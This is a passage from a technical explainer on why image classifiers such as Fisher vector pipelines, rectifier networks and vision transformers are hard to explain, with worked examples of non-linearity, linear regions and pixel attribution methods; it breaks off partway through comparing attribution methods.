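# The black-box problem in image classifiers: why non-linear transformations make predictions hard to explain

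## What an image classifier does, and what "black box" means

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "boat", "sheep" or "train". The black-box problem is the difficulty of explaining why an image got a particular score. Someone with access to the whole program can look up every number it uses and still not know why. Researchers have often blamed the non-linear steps between the pixels and the score.

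To a computer, an image is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a colour photograph has three intensities, for red, green and blue, so a small photograph of 500 by 375 pixels is 562,500 numbers. The classifier is a function f that turns these numbers, together called x, into a score f(x). *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses the convention that a score above zero means the class is present, a score below zero means it is absent, and zero is the point of greatest uncertainty. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector* (Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, 2013) describes the task as annotating an image with one or more keywords. Each class therefore has its own score, and a photograph of a person riding a horse should score high for both "horse" and "person".

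Engineers choose the general form of f, which contains many adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure then tunes these numbers until the scores agree with labels that people have attached to example images. ImageNet, one collection of such examples, held more than 14 million images of 22,000 concepts when Sánchez and colleagues wrote. A label usually applies to the whole image, so it records that the picture contains a boat but not where the boat is or which features make it one. Training can therefore make f rely on any cue that tends to accompany the label, such as the water under the boat, and a correct score does not prove that the boat itself contributed to it.

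### Two routes from pixels to a score

The older approach uses Fisher vectors. The program cuts the image into many small patches and computes a local descriptor for each, a list of numbers that summarises the patch, for instance by the directions of its edges. Engineers have already fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the descriptors of the training images. This statistical model treats all descriptors as coming from overlapping bell-shaped clusters, which serve as a vocabulary of visual prototypes. The Fisher vector summarises how the descriptors of one image deviate from that mixture. An earlier method, the bag of visual words, only counted how many descriptors were assigned to each prototype, and Sánchez and colleagues show that such counts are a special case of the Fisher vector. The program then rescales the vector, and a linear classifier multiplies each entry by a learned weight and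 adds up the results to get the score.

A deep network learns its features from training instead of using hand-designed descriptors. It consists of stacked layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and passes it through a fixed non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The first layer takes in the pixels, and the last produces the scores. Training adjusts the weights of all layers together, so nobody specifies what a neuron in an intermediate layer responds to.

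### Linear, additive and interacting inputs

An image with only two pixels is enough to define the terms. The pixels' brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2.

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the products. For example, if a model computes f = 4x₁ − 5x₂ from two pixels with values x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, the first pixel contributes 2 and the second −1, so the score is 1. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.4 to the score in every image.

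A non-linear model is any model without this property. In f = 8x₁² − 5x₂, brightening the first pixel by a given amount raises the score more if that pixel is already bright than if it is dark. The toy image still scores 2 − 1 = 1, and the two contributions are as easy to read off as before because the model is additive, meaning that its score is a sum of terms, linear or not, that each depend on one input.

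In f = 10x₁x₂ the score is also 1, but the formula has no separate term for either pixel. The pixels interact, which means that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Brightening the first pixel by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score here, but it would add 1 if the second pixel were fully bright and nothing if it were black.

Bach and colleagues write the additive case in general form as f(x) = b + α₁φ₁(x₁) + … + αₙφₙ(xₙ), where n is the number of inputs, b is a constant, the α's are weights and each φ is a function of a single input. They give each input its own term plus an equal share, b/n, of the constant. This division works even if the functions φ are irregular or discontinuous, so a non-linear response to one pixel does not by itself prevent the prediction from being divided among the inputs. But a classifier can hardly recognise shapes without interactions between pixels, because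 a dark pixel is part of a wheel only if the pixels around it make up the rest of the wheel.

### Attributions and heatmaps

The numbers 2 and −1 in the toy example are attributions, which express how much each input contributed to one prediction. For real classifiers, Bach and colleagues look for a value R for every pixel such that the values add up, at least approximately, to the score f(x). A pixel with a positive R counts as evidence for the class, and one with a negative R counts as evidence against it. Colouring each pixel according to its R produces a heatmap, an image of the same shape as the original that shows which regions raised the score and which lowered it.

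A saliency map is a heatmap that usually colours each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the classifier's score. It shows which region of the image the network used, but not what the network did with it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a dog for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that a saliency map holds for only one image, and that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The weights of a linear model, by contrast, describe its behaviour on every image.

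### Secrecy and opacity

Rudin defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and these two problems have different remedies. Her main example of the proprietary kind is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a person will be arrested again. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input, and Rudin reports that a model of three if-then rules about age and past crimes is equally accurate. If a company had kept those three rules secret, publishing them would have been enough to make the model understandable.

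Publishing an image classifier does much less to explain its predictions. One of the networks that Bach and colleagues set out to explain came with Caffe, an open-source software package, so anybody could download it and read its weights. Here, a black box is a model whose individual predictions people cannot explain even when they can see all its parameters. The philosopher Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, likewise leaves aside secrecy and the confusion of untrained users, and considers only opacity that affects the skilled people who build and run a system. She points out that someone with the weights and an input image could trace every neuron's response, layer by layer, to the network's classification. It would still be unclear why the network classified the image correctly and how much each neuron contributed.

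So a complete record of the calculation is available, but something is still missing. Lipton and Creel have each proposed terms for what that could be.

Lipton distinguishes three senses of transparency:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time.
- Decomposability: every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A step in a medical decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
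- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for instance, that it will always arrive at one and the same solution.

A lack of decomposability comes closest to explaining the black-box problem. The pixels and the score have plain meanings, but most of the quantities in between, such as the output of one neuron or one entry of a Fisher vector, have none that a person could put into words. Neither of the image classifiers described above is simulatable, since both involve far too many calculations, but size cannot be the whole problem. A linear model with one weight for each of 562,500 pixel values would also be too large to work through by hand, yet its score would still split exactly into contributions. (Lipton uses cases like this to dispute that linear models are more interpretable.) A lack of algorithmic transparency does not account for the problem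 either. Lipton grants this property to linear models and denies it to deep networks, but the classifier at the end of the Fisher vector route is linear, and its scores are no easier to explain in terms of pixels.

Creel instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn a system's inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. She illustrates run transparency with a balloon-borne telescope in which cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements. Studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the fault. Creel argues that a system can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others.

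In Creel's terms, the black-box problem is a lack of functional transparency, rather than run transparency, about a single decision of a trained model. She argues that deep networks lack functional transparency because people know how the learning algorithm works but not what procedure the network has learned. Functional transparency can be partial, and one of her examples is LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour on similar inputs. Creel counts this as a limited form of functional transparency because it brings out the part of the procedure that mattered for that decision, although she concedes that the original system never builds such a linear model. Pixel attributions are also meant to bring out that part of the procedure.

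Run transparency still matters for image classifiers because of the data. Researchers at Google generated pictures to show what a network had learned to look for under the label "dumbbell". The pictures included parts of muscular arms attached to the dumbbells, probably because the training photographs seldom showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. Creel counts this discovery as a case of run transparency because it revealed a feature of the training set.

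### The claim about non-linearity

In 2015, neural networks and bag-of-words models, the family that includes Fisher vectors, were both among the top entries in image classification competitions. Bach and colleagues observed that both acted as black boxes, and attributed this to "the non-linearity of the various mappings" from raw pixels to features and from features to the final score. They considered the lack of interpretability a serious drawback because it keeps human experts from checking a decision, and because a bare yes or no is of little use to someone who needs to know where in the image a structure lies or how it is built.

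Later the same year, *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) repeated the diagnosis for Fisher vector classifiers and deep networks, stating that the non-linear transformations in both "have so far prevented transparent and interpretable reasoning". The paper applies a linear support vector machine, a standard method for learning the weights of a linear model, to the Fisher vectors. It still calls the whole model a "non-linear black box" because the prediction depends on the pixels in a non-linear way.

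They also assumed that the models contain "inherent structured reasoning", which people cannot yet read. That is a stronger assumption than the diagnosis, because a score could depend on the pixels in a way too complicated for any short explanation. Both papers present the statement about non-linearity at the outset as the reason for developing an explanation method, rather than as an experimental result. The statement combines a fact, that the models are non-linear in their pixels, with a causal claim, that this is why nobody can explain their scores. The additive model is a reason to treat the two separately, since its curve does not make its scores hard to explain.

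Fisher vectors are now mainly of historical interest. In 2025 and 2026, the usual image classifiers are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between them. Models trained on images paired with text can also classify an image by comparing it with the written names of the classes. All of these models pass the pixels through many non-linear layers, and in a transformer even how strongly one patch affects another depends on the image's content. The question that Bach and colleagues raised in 2015 therefore applies to them too.

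## Where the non-linear steps sit in Fisher vector classifiers and deep networks

Fisher vector classifiers and deep networks both alternate linear steps, such as weighted sums and averages, with non-linear ones. Some non-linear steps only transform each input separately, which leaves a model additive, while others make inputs interact.

### Origin of the Fisher vector

The Fisher vector began as a way to classify biological sequences. In *Exploiting generative models in discriminative classifiers* (1998), Jaakkola and Haussler proposed a way to combine two kinds of statistical model. A generative model gives the probability of every possible example and easily handles sequences of different lengths. A discriminative model, such as a support vector machine, only separates one class from another. It often does so more accurately than a generative model, but it needs a way to compare examples.

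Their solution was to use the gradient of the generative model's log-likelihood, which has one entry for each model parameter. Each entry measures how a small change in that parameter would change the log-probability of the example. The number of entries does not depend on the length of the example, so a discriminative model can take the gradient as input. Jaakkola and Haussler called this gradient the Fisher score and used it to build the Fisher kernel, a measure of similarity between examples.

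The idea of classifying with the gradients of a generative model was tested on 9,350 fragments of roundworm DNA, each 25 letters long, of which 2,029 contained a true boundary between parts of a gene. The generative model was deliberately the poorest possible. It gave each of the four DNA letters a probability of 1/4 at every position, so it could not tell any two fragments apart. A classifier that used its gradients still made fewer errors than two much better generative models did on their own.

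Perronnin and Dance (2007), in *Fisher Kernels on Visual Vocabularies for Image Categorization*, brought the Fisher kernel to images, using a mixture of Gaussians as the generative model of local descriptors. Perronnin, Sanchez and Mensink (2010), in *Improving the Fisher Kernel for Large Scale Image Classification*, acknowledged that this richer representation had not yet proved better in practice than the bag of visual words. With several modifications, they raised its average precision from 47.9% to 58.3% on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of about 10,000 photographs in 20 classes. Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks the images that contain a class above those that do not. Two of the modifications, a signed square root and a length normalisation, are non-linear, so some of the steps that researchers later blamed for the black box had been added to improve accuracy.

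*Deep Fisher Kernels* (Sydorov, Sakurada and Lampert) describes the resulting classifier as a five-layer network in which each layer applies a linear operation and then a non-linear one. The table below follows the paper's labels, except for the squared deviations, which the paper groups with the linear operations.

| Operation, in order | Type |
|---|---|
| Filter the patch for changes in brightness | linear |
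| Pool the edges by direction | non-linear |
| Project the descriptor onto fewer numbers | linear |
| Scale the descriptor to unit length | non-linear |
| Subtract each Gaussian's mean (first order) | linear |
| Square the deviation (second order) | non-linear |
| Multiply by the soft assignment | non-linear |
| Average over all patches | linear |
| Take the signed square root and normalise the length | non-linear |
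| Compute the weighted sum (support vector machine) | linear |
| Turn the sign of the score into a yes or no | non-linear |

### Local descriptors

Sánchez and colleagues shrink large images to 100,000 pixels and cut out patches of 24 by 24 pixels, one every 4 pixels, at five scales. This gives about 10,000 overlapping patches per image. One of the descriptors they compute for each patch is SIFT, a list of 128 numbers that records the strength and direction of the edges in each part of the patch.

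SIFT first subtracts neighbouring pixel values from one another, which is a linear operation. It then calculates the strength and direction of the edge at each pixel, which is where pixels first interact, and adds up the strengths by direction. If the brightness rises by 3 units from left to right and by 4 units from top to bottom, the strength of the edge is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and this formula can't be split into a separate term for each difference.

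Next, principal component analysis (PCA), a linear step, reduces the descriptor's 128 numbers to 64 weighted sums of them. Sánchez and colleagues measured an average precision of 54.5% without PCA and more than 60% with 48 or more components. In the version Sydorov and colleagues describe, the program then divides the descriptor by its own length, so each of its numbers depends on all the others.

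### Soft assignment and deviations

The program compares each descriptor z with every Gaussian in the mixture. It first computes the soft assignment γₖ(z), which is the probability that Gaussian k produced the descriptor:

γₖ(z) = wₖuₖ(z) / [w₁u₁(z) + … + w_K u_K(z)]

Here K is the number of Gaussians, uₖ(z) is the height of Gaussian k at z, and wₖ is the weight of that Gaussian in the mixture. The assignments of a descriptor always sum to 1. With μₖ for the mean of the Gaussian and σₖ for its standard deviation, the entries of the Fisher vector are:

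- zeroth order: (γₖ(z) − wₖ) / √wₖ
- first order: γₖ(z) · (z − μₖ) / (σₖ√wₖ)
- second order: γₖ(z) · [(z − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1] / √(2wₖ)

These are the gradients of the log-likelihood with respect to the Gaussian's weight, mean and standard deviation, rescaled to make them comparable. A positive first-order entry means that the mixture would fit the descriptor better if the Gaussian's mean were larger, and a positive second-order entry means that it would fit better if the standard deviation were larger.

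A descriptor of 64 numbers has 64 first-order and 64 second-order entries for each Gaussian. Sánchez and colleagues usually use 256 Gaussians and leave out the zeroth-order entries, which gives a vector of 32,768 numbers. They compute one vector for the whole image and one for each of its top, middle and bottom strips, for a total of 131,072 numbers per image.

A small example shows how the first-order entry behaves. Suppose that a descriptor is a single number and that the mixture has two Gaussians, with means 0 and 4, unit variance and equal weights. The assignment to the first Gaussian then simplifies to γ₁(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(4z − 8)), and four equally spaced descriptors give these values:

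| Descriptor z | Assignment to first Gaussian | First-order entry | Second-order entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.39 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Moving the descriptor from 0 to 1 raises the first-order entry by 1.39. Between 1 and 2, the entry climbs to about 1.9 and falls back to nearly its value at 1. Moving the descriptor from 2 to 3 lowers the entry by about 1.3. The deviation from the mean grows steadily, but the assignment shrinks, and beyond a certain point it shrinks faster than the deviation grows. So a large first-order entry means that the descriptor is some way from the prototype but still close enough to belong to it. A small entry can mean either that the descriptor sits exactly on the prototype or that it belongs to another one.

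With a single number per descriptor, this step only makes the response non-linear in that number. A real descriptor has 64 numbers, and the soft assignment depends on all of them. The first-order entry for the 12th number, for example, is that number's deviation multiplied by the soft assignment, so a change in one of the other numbers can bring the entry close to zero even if the 12th stays the same.

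On real images the assignments are fairly sharp. Sánchez and colleagues found that more than 70% of descriptors had an assignment of at least 0.5 to one Gaussian. If every assignment were exactly 0 or 1, the first-order entry would change linearly with the descriptor while the descriptor stayed with the same prototype, and would jump when it crossed to another. VLAD, a simplified relative of the Fisher vector, works this way, assigning each descriptor to the nearest prototype and adding up the deviations.

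### Averaging and normalisation

The program next averages each entry over all the patches. Averaging is linear, but it discards the positions of the patches, except for the division into strips, and lets opposite deviations cancel. In the example, descriptors at −1 and 1 have first-order entries of about −1.41 and 1.39, which average to almost zero, as do the entries of two descriptors at 0. The second-order entries still distinguish the two cases, since they average 0 in the first and −1 in the second.

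If the program passed this average straight to the linear classifier, the score would be a constant plus one term for each patch, and the term would depend on nothing outside the patch. Written out, it would be

f = b + (1/T) · [c·Ψ(z₁) + … + c·Ψ(z_T)]

where T is the number of patches, Ψ(z) is the list of entries for one descriptor, and c is the list of weights in the classifier. Pixels would still interact within a patch, but the classifier would be additive over patches, and each patch would have an exact contribution. The two normalisations that follow destroy this property.

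The signed square root replaces each averaged entry v with sign(v)·√|v|, so that 4 becomes 2 and −9 becomes −3. It acts on each entry separately, but each entry is a sum over patches, and the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. A patch that raises an entry from 0 to 1 raises its square root by 1, but one that raises the entry from 99 to 100 raises the square root by about 0.05. The effect of a patch therefore depends on how many similar patches the image contains.

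Engineers want this effect because it reduces the influence of repetition. The formula for the Fisher vector treats patches as independent, although neighbouring patches overlap and a repetitive texture produces the same descriptor hundreds of times. Sánchez and colleagues checked this explanation by varying the distance between patches. The square root raised the average precision by 1.8 percentage points when patches were 24 pixels apart and did not overlap, and by 4.5 points when they were 4 pixels apart.

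Length normalisation divides every entry by the length of the whole vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Suppose an image has the raw vector (4, 0). The signed square root turns this into (2, 0), which has length 2, so the final vector is (1, 0). Now suppose other patches in the image change and the raw vector becomes (4, 12). The square roots are 2 and 3.46, the length is 4, and the final vector is (0.5, 0.87). The first entry has fallen from 1 to 0.5, although the patches that produced it have not changed. A change anywhere in the image can therefore alter the contribution of every patch.

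The two steps combine into one formula. Because the squares of the square roots are the absolute values of the raw entries, the normalised entry is

φⱼ = sign(vⱼ) · √(|vⱼ| / ‖v‖₁)

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. In the vector (4, 12), the entry 4 makes up a quarter of the total of 16, and the square root of a quarter is 0.5. If the linear classifier compares two images by multiplying their normalised entries and adding up the products, the result is

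k(v, v′) = Σⱼ sign(vⱼv′ⱼ) · √(|vⱼ|/‖v‖₁ · |v′ⱼ|/‖v′‖₁)

According to *Analyzing Classifiers*, a linear support vector machine on the normalised Fisher vectors is the same classifier as a support vector machine with Hellinger's kernel on the raw vectors. Hellinger's kernel, also known as the Bhattacharyya kernel, measures the similarity between two probability distributions. Signs are added here because the entries of a Fisher vector can be negative. The last stage is therefore linear only if the normalisation is counted as part of the image's description rather than part of the classifier.

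Without the strips, the raw vectors reached an average precision of 49.6% with SIFT descriptors. The square root alone raised this to 57.9%, length normalisation alone to 54.2%, and the two together to 59.6%. On this benchmark, a classifier that is additive over patches therefore scores ten percentage points lower than one that uses both steps. Sánchez and colleagues are less sure why length normalisation helps. They favoured a general explanation, that a linear classifier compares high-dimensional vectors better if they all have the same length. Another explanation is that normalisation cancels out the amount of uninformative background in an image. However, it still raised the average precision from 57.2% to 64.4% on photographs cropped to a single object, which have little background, and they took this as evidence against the background explanation.

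The support vector machine then computes its weighted sum of the normalised entries:

f = b + c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + …

The score splits exactly among the entries φⱼ. Splitting it further among the pixels is difficult because each entry combines thousands of overlapping patches and is divided by a number that depends on the whole image.

### Rectified units and max-pooling

Most convolutional networks use a much simpler non-linear function. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, takes a weighted sum a of the outputs below it and returns max(0, a). Max-pooling takes a small group of neighbouring outputs and returns the largest. If the group is (3, 5), the result is 5. Raising the 3 to 4 doesn't change the result, but raising it to 6 makes the result 6.

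Each of these functions is made of linear pieces. A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and max-pooling outputs the same member of a group for as long as that member is the largest. *Sharp bounds for the number of regions of maxout networks*, a 2021 paper on networks whose units take the maximum of several weighted sums, uses the rule that chaining continuous piecewise linear functions gives another continuous piecewise linear function. The score from a network of weighted sums, rectified units and max-pooling is therefore a piecewise linear function of the pixels. The space of possible images divides into regions, and within each region the score is exactly a constant plus a weighted sum of the pixels, with fixed weights.

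A network with two pixels and two rectified units is small enough to write out:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
f = 2h₂ − 5h₁

For the image x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2, the first unit is off, the second is on, and the score is 0.6. In this region the network is the linear model f = 2x₁ − 2x₂. If the first pixel brightens to 0.9, the first unit also switches on, and the network becomes the linear model f = −3x₁ − 7x₂ + 5, which gives a score of 0.9. The first pixel's weight changes from 2 to −3, so brightening this pixel raises the score until the pixel reaches 0.8 and lowers the score after that.

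The value of the first pixel at which the first unit switches on depends on the second pixel. If x₂ were 0.4 instead of 0.2, the unit would switch on when the first pixel reached 0.6. The pixels interact, as patches do in the Fisher vector, because the model applies a non-linear function to a sum. A rectified unit that received only one pixel would leave the model additive.

The linear model for a given image is easy to compute. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how to note which linear piece each unit uses for an example, then multiply the weights together layer by layer. The resulting weights are the gradient of the score, which some explanation methods display directly as a heatmap.

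Some convolutional networks from this period do not fit the description exactly. Sydorov and colleagues mention that some, including the winner of the 2012 ImageNet challenge, also divide each neuron's output by a measure of the size of its neighbours' outputs. This division is curved everywhere, and it couples neurons much as length normalisation couples the entries of a Fisher vector. Batch normalisation, which became common later, does not have this effect when the network classifies a new image, because it then divides by constants stored during training.

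### How many linear regions there are

If a network had only a few regions, people could in principle inspect the linear model of each one. For a single layer, Montúfar and colleagues give the largest possible number. Each rectified unit switches at a flat boundary, which is a straight line if there are two inputs. With n units and n₀ inputs, the boundaries cut the space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, n₀)

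regions, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j units out of n. Two units and two pixels give 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 regions, which the small network above attains. Twenty units and two pixels give 1 + 20 + 190 = 211.

Depth can greatly increase this number. Montúfar and colleagues explain this as folding. A layer that computes the absolute values of two inputs sends the points (1, 2), (−1, 2), (1, −2) and (−1, −2) to the same output, as if someone had folded a sheet of paper along both axes. Any pattern the next layer produces on the folded sheet then appears in all four quarters of the original. If each further layer folds the sheet again, the number of copies multiplies.

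The number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth even when a network has only one input, between 0 and 1. Two rectified units can fold this interval in half and stretch it back to its original length. Ten such layers, with 20 units in total, divide the interval into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 linear pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer can produce at most 21. The 2017 paper *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* constructs rectifier networks with the same exponential growth for inputs of any dimension. A network of N rectified units can have at most 2ᴺ regions, since each unit is either on or off.

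These results concern the maximum over all possible settings of the weights, and training need not come anywhere near it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, study the typical number instead. They count activation regions, within which every unit stays either on or off. Two neighbouring activation regions occasionally share the same linear model, but usually the two counts are close. They prove that, for random weights and under mild conditions, the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

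(T · N)^n₀ / n₀!

where N is the number of neurons, n₀ is the number of inputs, and T is a constant (unrelated to the number of patches above). The number of layers does not appear in the formula. They explain this by what a large number of regions would require: a typical neuron would have to switch on and off many times as the input moved along, which calls for either very steep or very finely coordinated weights. Random initialisation is unlikely to produce such weights, and ordinary training seems to have trouble finding them.

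Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, and counted the regions during training. They counted on two-dimensional slices through the input space, each passing through the origin and two training images. The number started near N²/2, as their theory predicts, dipped slightly, recovered, and never grew exponentially during 20 passes through the data. For three layers of 20 units, N²/2 is 1,800, while 60 units have 2⁶⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, or about a billion billion. Even when they trained networks to memorise random labels, a task for which more regions would help, the number stayed close to its starting value.

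That is few compared with the maximum, but it may still be far too many to inspect. The exponent in the bound is the number of inputs, and a colour photograph has hundreds of thousands. If the network has fewer neurons than inputs, Hanin and Rolnick's bound becomes 2ᴺ, which is no restriction. Their theorem also excludes networks that reuse the same weights in several places, such as convolutional networks.

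A companion paper, Hanin and Rolnick's *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), considers the number of regions along a straight line through the space of images, such as the line traced when one photograph fades gradually into another. In a newly initialised network, the average number of regions along such a line grows in proportion to the number of neurons. The paper's experiments suggest that the number also stays far below exponential after training. A large network therefore has a different linear model for many of the intermediate pictures, but it does not reach the complexity that its depth would allow. Region counts also don't measure how much the weights change from one region to the next, and a thousand regions with nearly identical weights would behave almost like a single linear model.

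### Attention and normalisation in vision transformers

A vision transformer does not divide the space of images into linear regions. A typical one cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches, uses a linear map to turn each patch into a list of numbers, and then updates these lists in a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention step, normalisation layers and a small network that processes each patch separately.

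In the attention step, the program computes three further lists for each patch i, all of them linear functions of its current list: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The share of attention that patch i gives to patch j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

where d is the length of the query. This function, called softmax, turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. The output for patch i is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its share. An attention layer usually does this several times in parallel, with different learned weights.

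If there are only three patches and the numbers inside the exponentials are 2, 0 and 0, the first patch has a share of 0.79. If the third patch changes so that its number is also 2, the first patch's share drops to 0.47, although the first patch has not changed. The query and the key both come from the image, so the program multiplies one part of the image by another even before it applies the exponential. It then multiplies the resulting share by a value that also comes from the image.

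The Fisher vector also uses softmax, since the soft assignment γₖ(z) is a softmax of the logarithms of wₖuₖ(z). A Fisher vector classifier compares each descriptor with Gaussians that stay the same for every image, whereas a transformer compares each patch with the other patches in the same image. The transformer's "prototypes" therefore change from one image to the next, and each block computes a new set from the previous block's output.

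Layer normalisation takes the list of numbers for one patch, subtracts their mean, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Before the scale and shift, the list (0, 3, 6) becomes (−1.22, 0, 1.22). If only the last number changes, giving (0, 3, 12), the result is (−0.98, −0.39, 1.37). The middle output falls from 0 to −0.39 even though its input is still 3. Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the list it is processing, so it remains non-linear when the network classifies a new image.

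The small networks inside the blocks usually replace the rectified unit with a smooth curve such as GELU, which multiplies a by the probability that a standard normal variable is less than a. GELU is almost the same as a rectified unit for large positive or negative a, but it bends gradually around zero. Because the blocks contain these curves, as well as softmax and layer normalisation, a linear model fitted at one image is in general only approximate for neighbouring images, however close they are. In a rectifier network, the linear model is exact throughout the linear region that contains the image.

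### Fixed steps and learned steps

Both kinds of classifier transform their inputs non-linearly, and some of their operations are nearly the same. Sydorov and colleagues point out that the early layers of a convolutional network trained on photographs learn to detect edge directions and pool them over small areas, which is roughly what SIFT does. The network's last layer is a linear classifier, like the support vector machine at the end of the Fisher vector pipeline. They conclude that the main difference is in the layers between.

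In a Fisher vector classifier, engineers chose those middle operations by hand. The mixture has about 33,000 parameters (256 weights, plus 64 means and 64 standard deviations for each Gaussian), and the program fits them to descriptors without using labels. Training on labels changes only the weights of the final sum. In a deep network, training on labels sets the weights in every layer, and these determine which inputs switch on each rectified unit. The formula max(0, a) is simpler than anything in the Fisher vector, but the network applies it to hundreds of thousands of learned sums, many of which take the outputs of other rectified units as inputs.

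The dividing line is not absolute, because the Gaussians can also be trained on labels, as Sydorov and colleagues did. Their algorithm finds the best support vector machine for the current mixture, shifts the weights, means and variances of the Gaussians slightly to reduce the classification error, and repeats. This improved accuracy, and the result was still a Fisher vector classifier with the same formulas. But its Gaussians no longer simply describe which patches are common in photographs, because training has adjusted them to help separate the classes.

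With the ordinary mixture, each entry of the Fisher vector has a definition before the classifier is trained, such as "the average deviation of the 12th descriptor number from the mean of Gaussian 40". That definition is less informative than it sounds, because the 12th number is a weighted sum of 128 edge measurements and has no name. For a neuron in the middle of a deep network, the definition available before training gives only the general form, a weighted sum followed by a rectifier, and people have to find out after training what makes the neuron respond.

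## Why a non-linear score has no single division among pixels

Fisher vector classifiers and deep networks both make pixels interact, but it takes several more steps to conclude that their predictions are opaque. In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. A prediction is transparent if someone can say what each input contributed to it.
2. In a linear model, each input contributes through a fixed weight, and the contributions add up to the score.
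3. In a non-linear model, the effect of one input depends on the values of the others.
4. A non-linear model therefore has neither one list of weights that holds for every image nor one correct division of the score for a single image.
5. So its predictions are not transparent.

Non-linearity enters only at premises 3 and 4. Premises 1 and 2 are also open to question, as Lipton's doubts about linear models suggest.

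### How one input changes the effect of another

Exclusive-or is about the simplest function that fits premise 3. Its output, f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. An edge detector for two neighbouring pixels could work this way, responding whenever one pixel is bright and the other dark. Brightening the first pixel from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if the second pixel is dark and lowers it by 1 if the second pixel is bright. Whether a bright first pixel is evidence for an edge therefore depends on its neighbour. No additive model can reproduce this function, even if it applies a non-linear function to each pixel before adding, because the same change to the first pixel always has the same effect in an additive model.

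Premise 3 is too broad, though, because it is true only of models with interactions, not of additive ones such as f = 8x₁² − 5x₂. *H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on explaining image classifiers, uses a definition of interaction that covers any number of inputs. A function contains an interaction over a set of inputs if it does not equal any sum of functions that each leave out one member of the set. So x₁x₂x₃ contains an interaction among all three inputs, but x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ contains only interactions between pairs.

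*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) uses a figure about iris flowers to show why non-linear models are hard to explain. Two classifiers separate the species *Iris setosa* from two other species by the length and width of the sepals, the leaf-like parts beneath the petals. The linear classifier relies on sepal width for every flower, while the non-linear classifier relies on a different combination of width and length for each one.

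This figure supports the first half of premise 4 better than it supports premise 3, because weights can change between examples without any interaction. In f = 8x₁² − 5x₂, for example, the slope for the first pixel changes with x₁ even though the two pixels don't interact. No non-linear model has a single list of weights, but an additive one, unlike a model with interactions, has a fixed curve for each input, which is nearly as useful.

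In the same figure, a deep network recognised some ships mainly by the wheelhouse, and others by the sails or the bow. When Lapuschkin and colleagues averaged the heatmaps of many ships, which gives a single list of important regions, the centre of the image ranked highest. That probably reflects where photographers place ships more than how the network recognises any one of them.

### Four ways to divide the same score

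Suppose a model scores a two-pixel image by computing f = x₁x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values. If both pixels are 1, the score is 1. The baseline, meaning the image used for comparison, is black, so both its pixels and its score are 0. Four common methods each give a different answer for how much each pixel contributed to the score of 1.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. When both pixels equal 1, the slopes are x₂² = 1 for the first pixel and 2x₁x₂ = 2 for the second, so the attributions are also 1 and 2. Brightening the first pixel slightly raises the score by about the same amount, and brightening the second slightly raises it by about twice as much.

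Occlusion replaces one input at a time with its baseline value and records how far the score falls. On photographs, programs usually cover a whole region with a grey square. In this example, blacking out either pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each pixel gets an attribution of 1, and their joint effect is counted twice.

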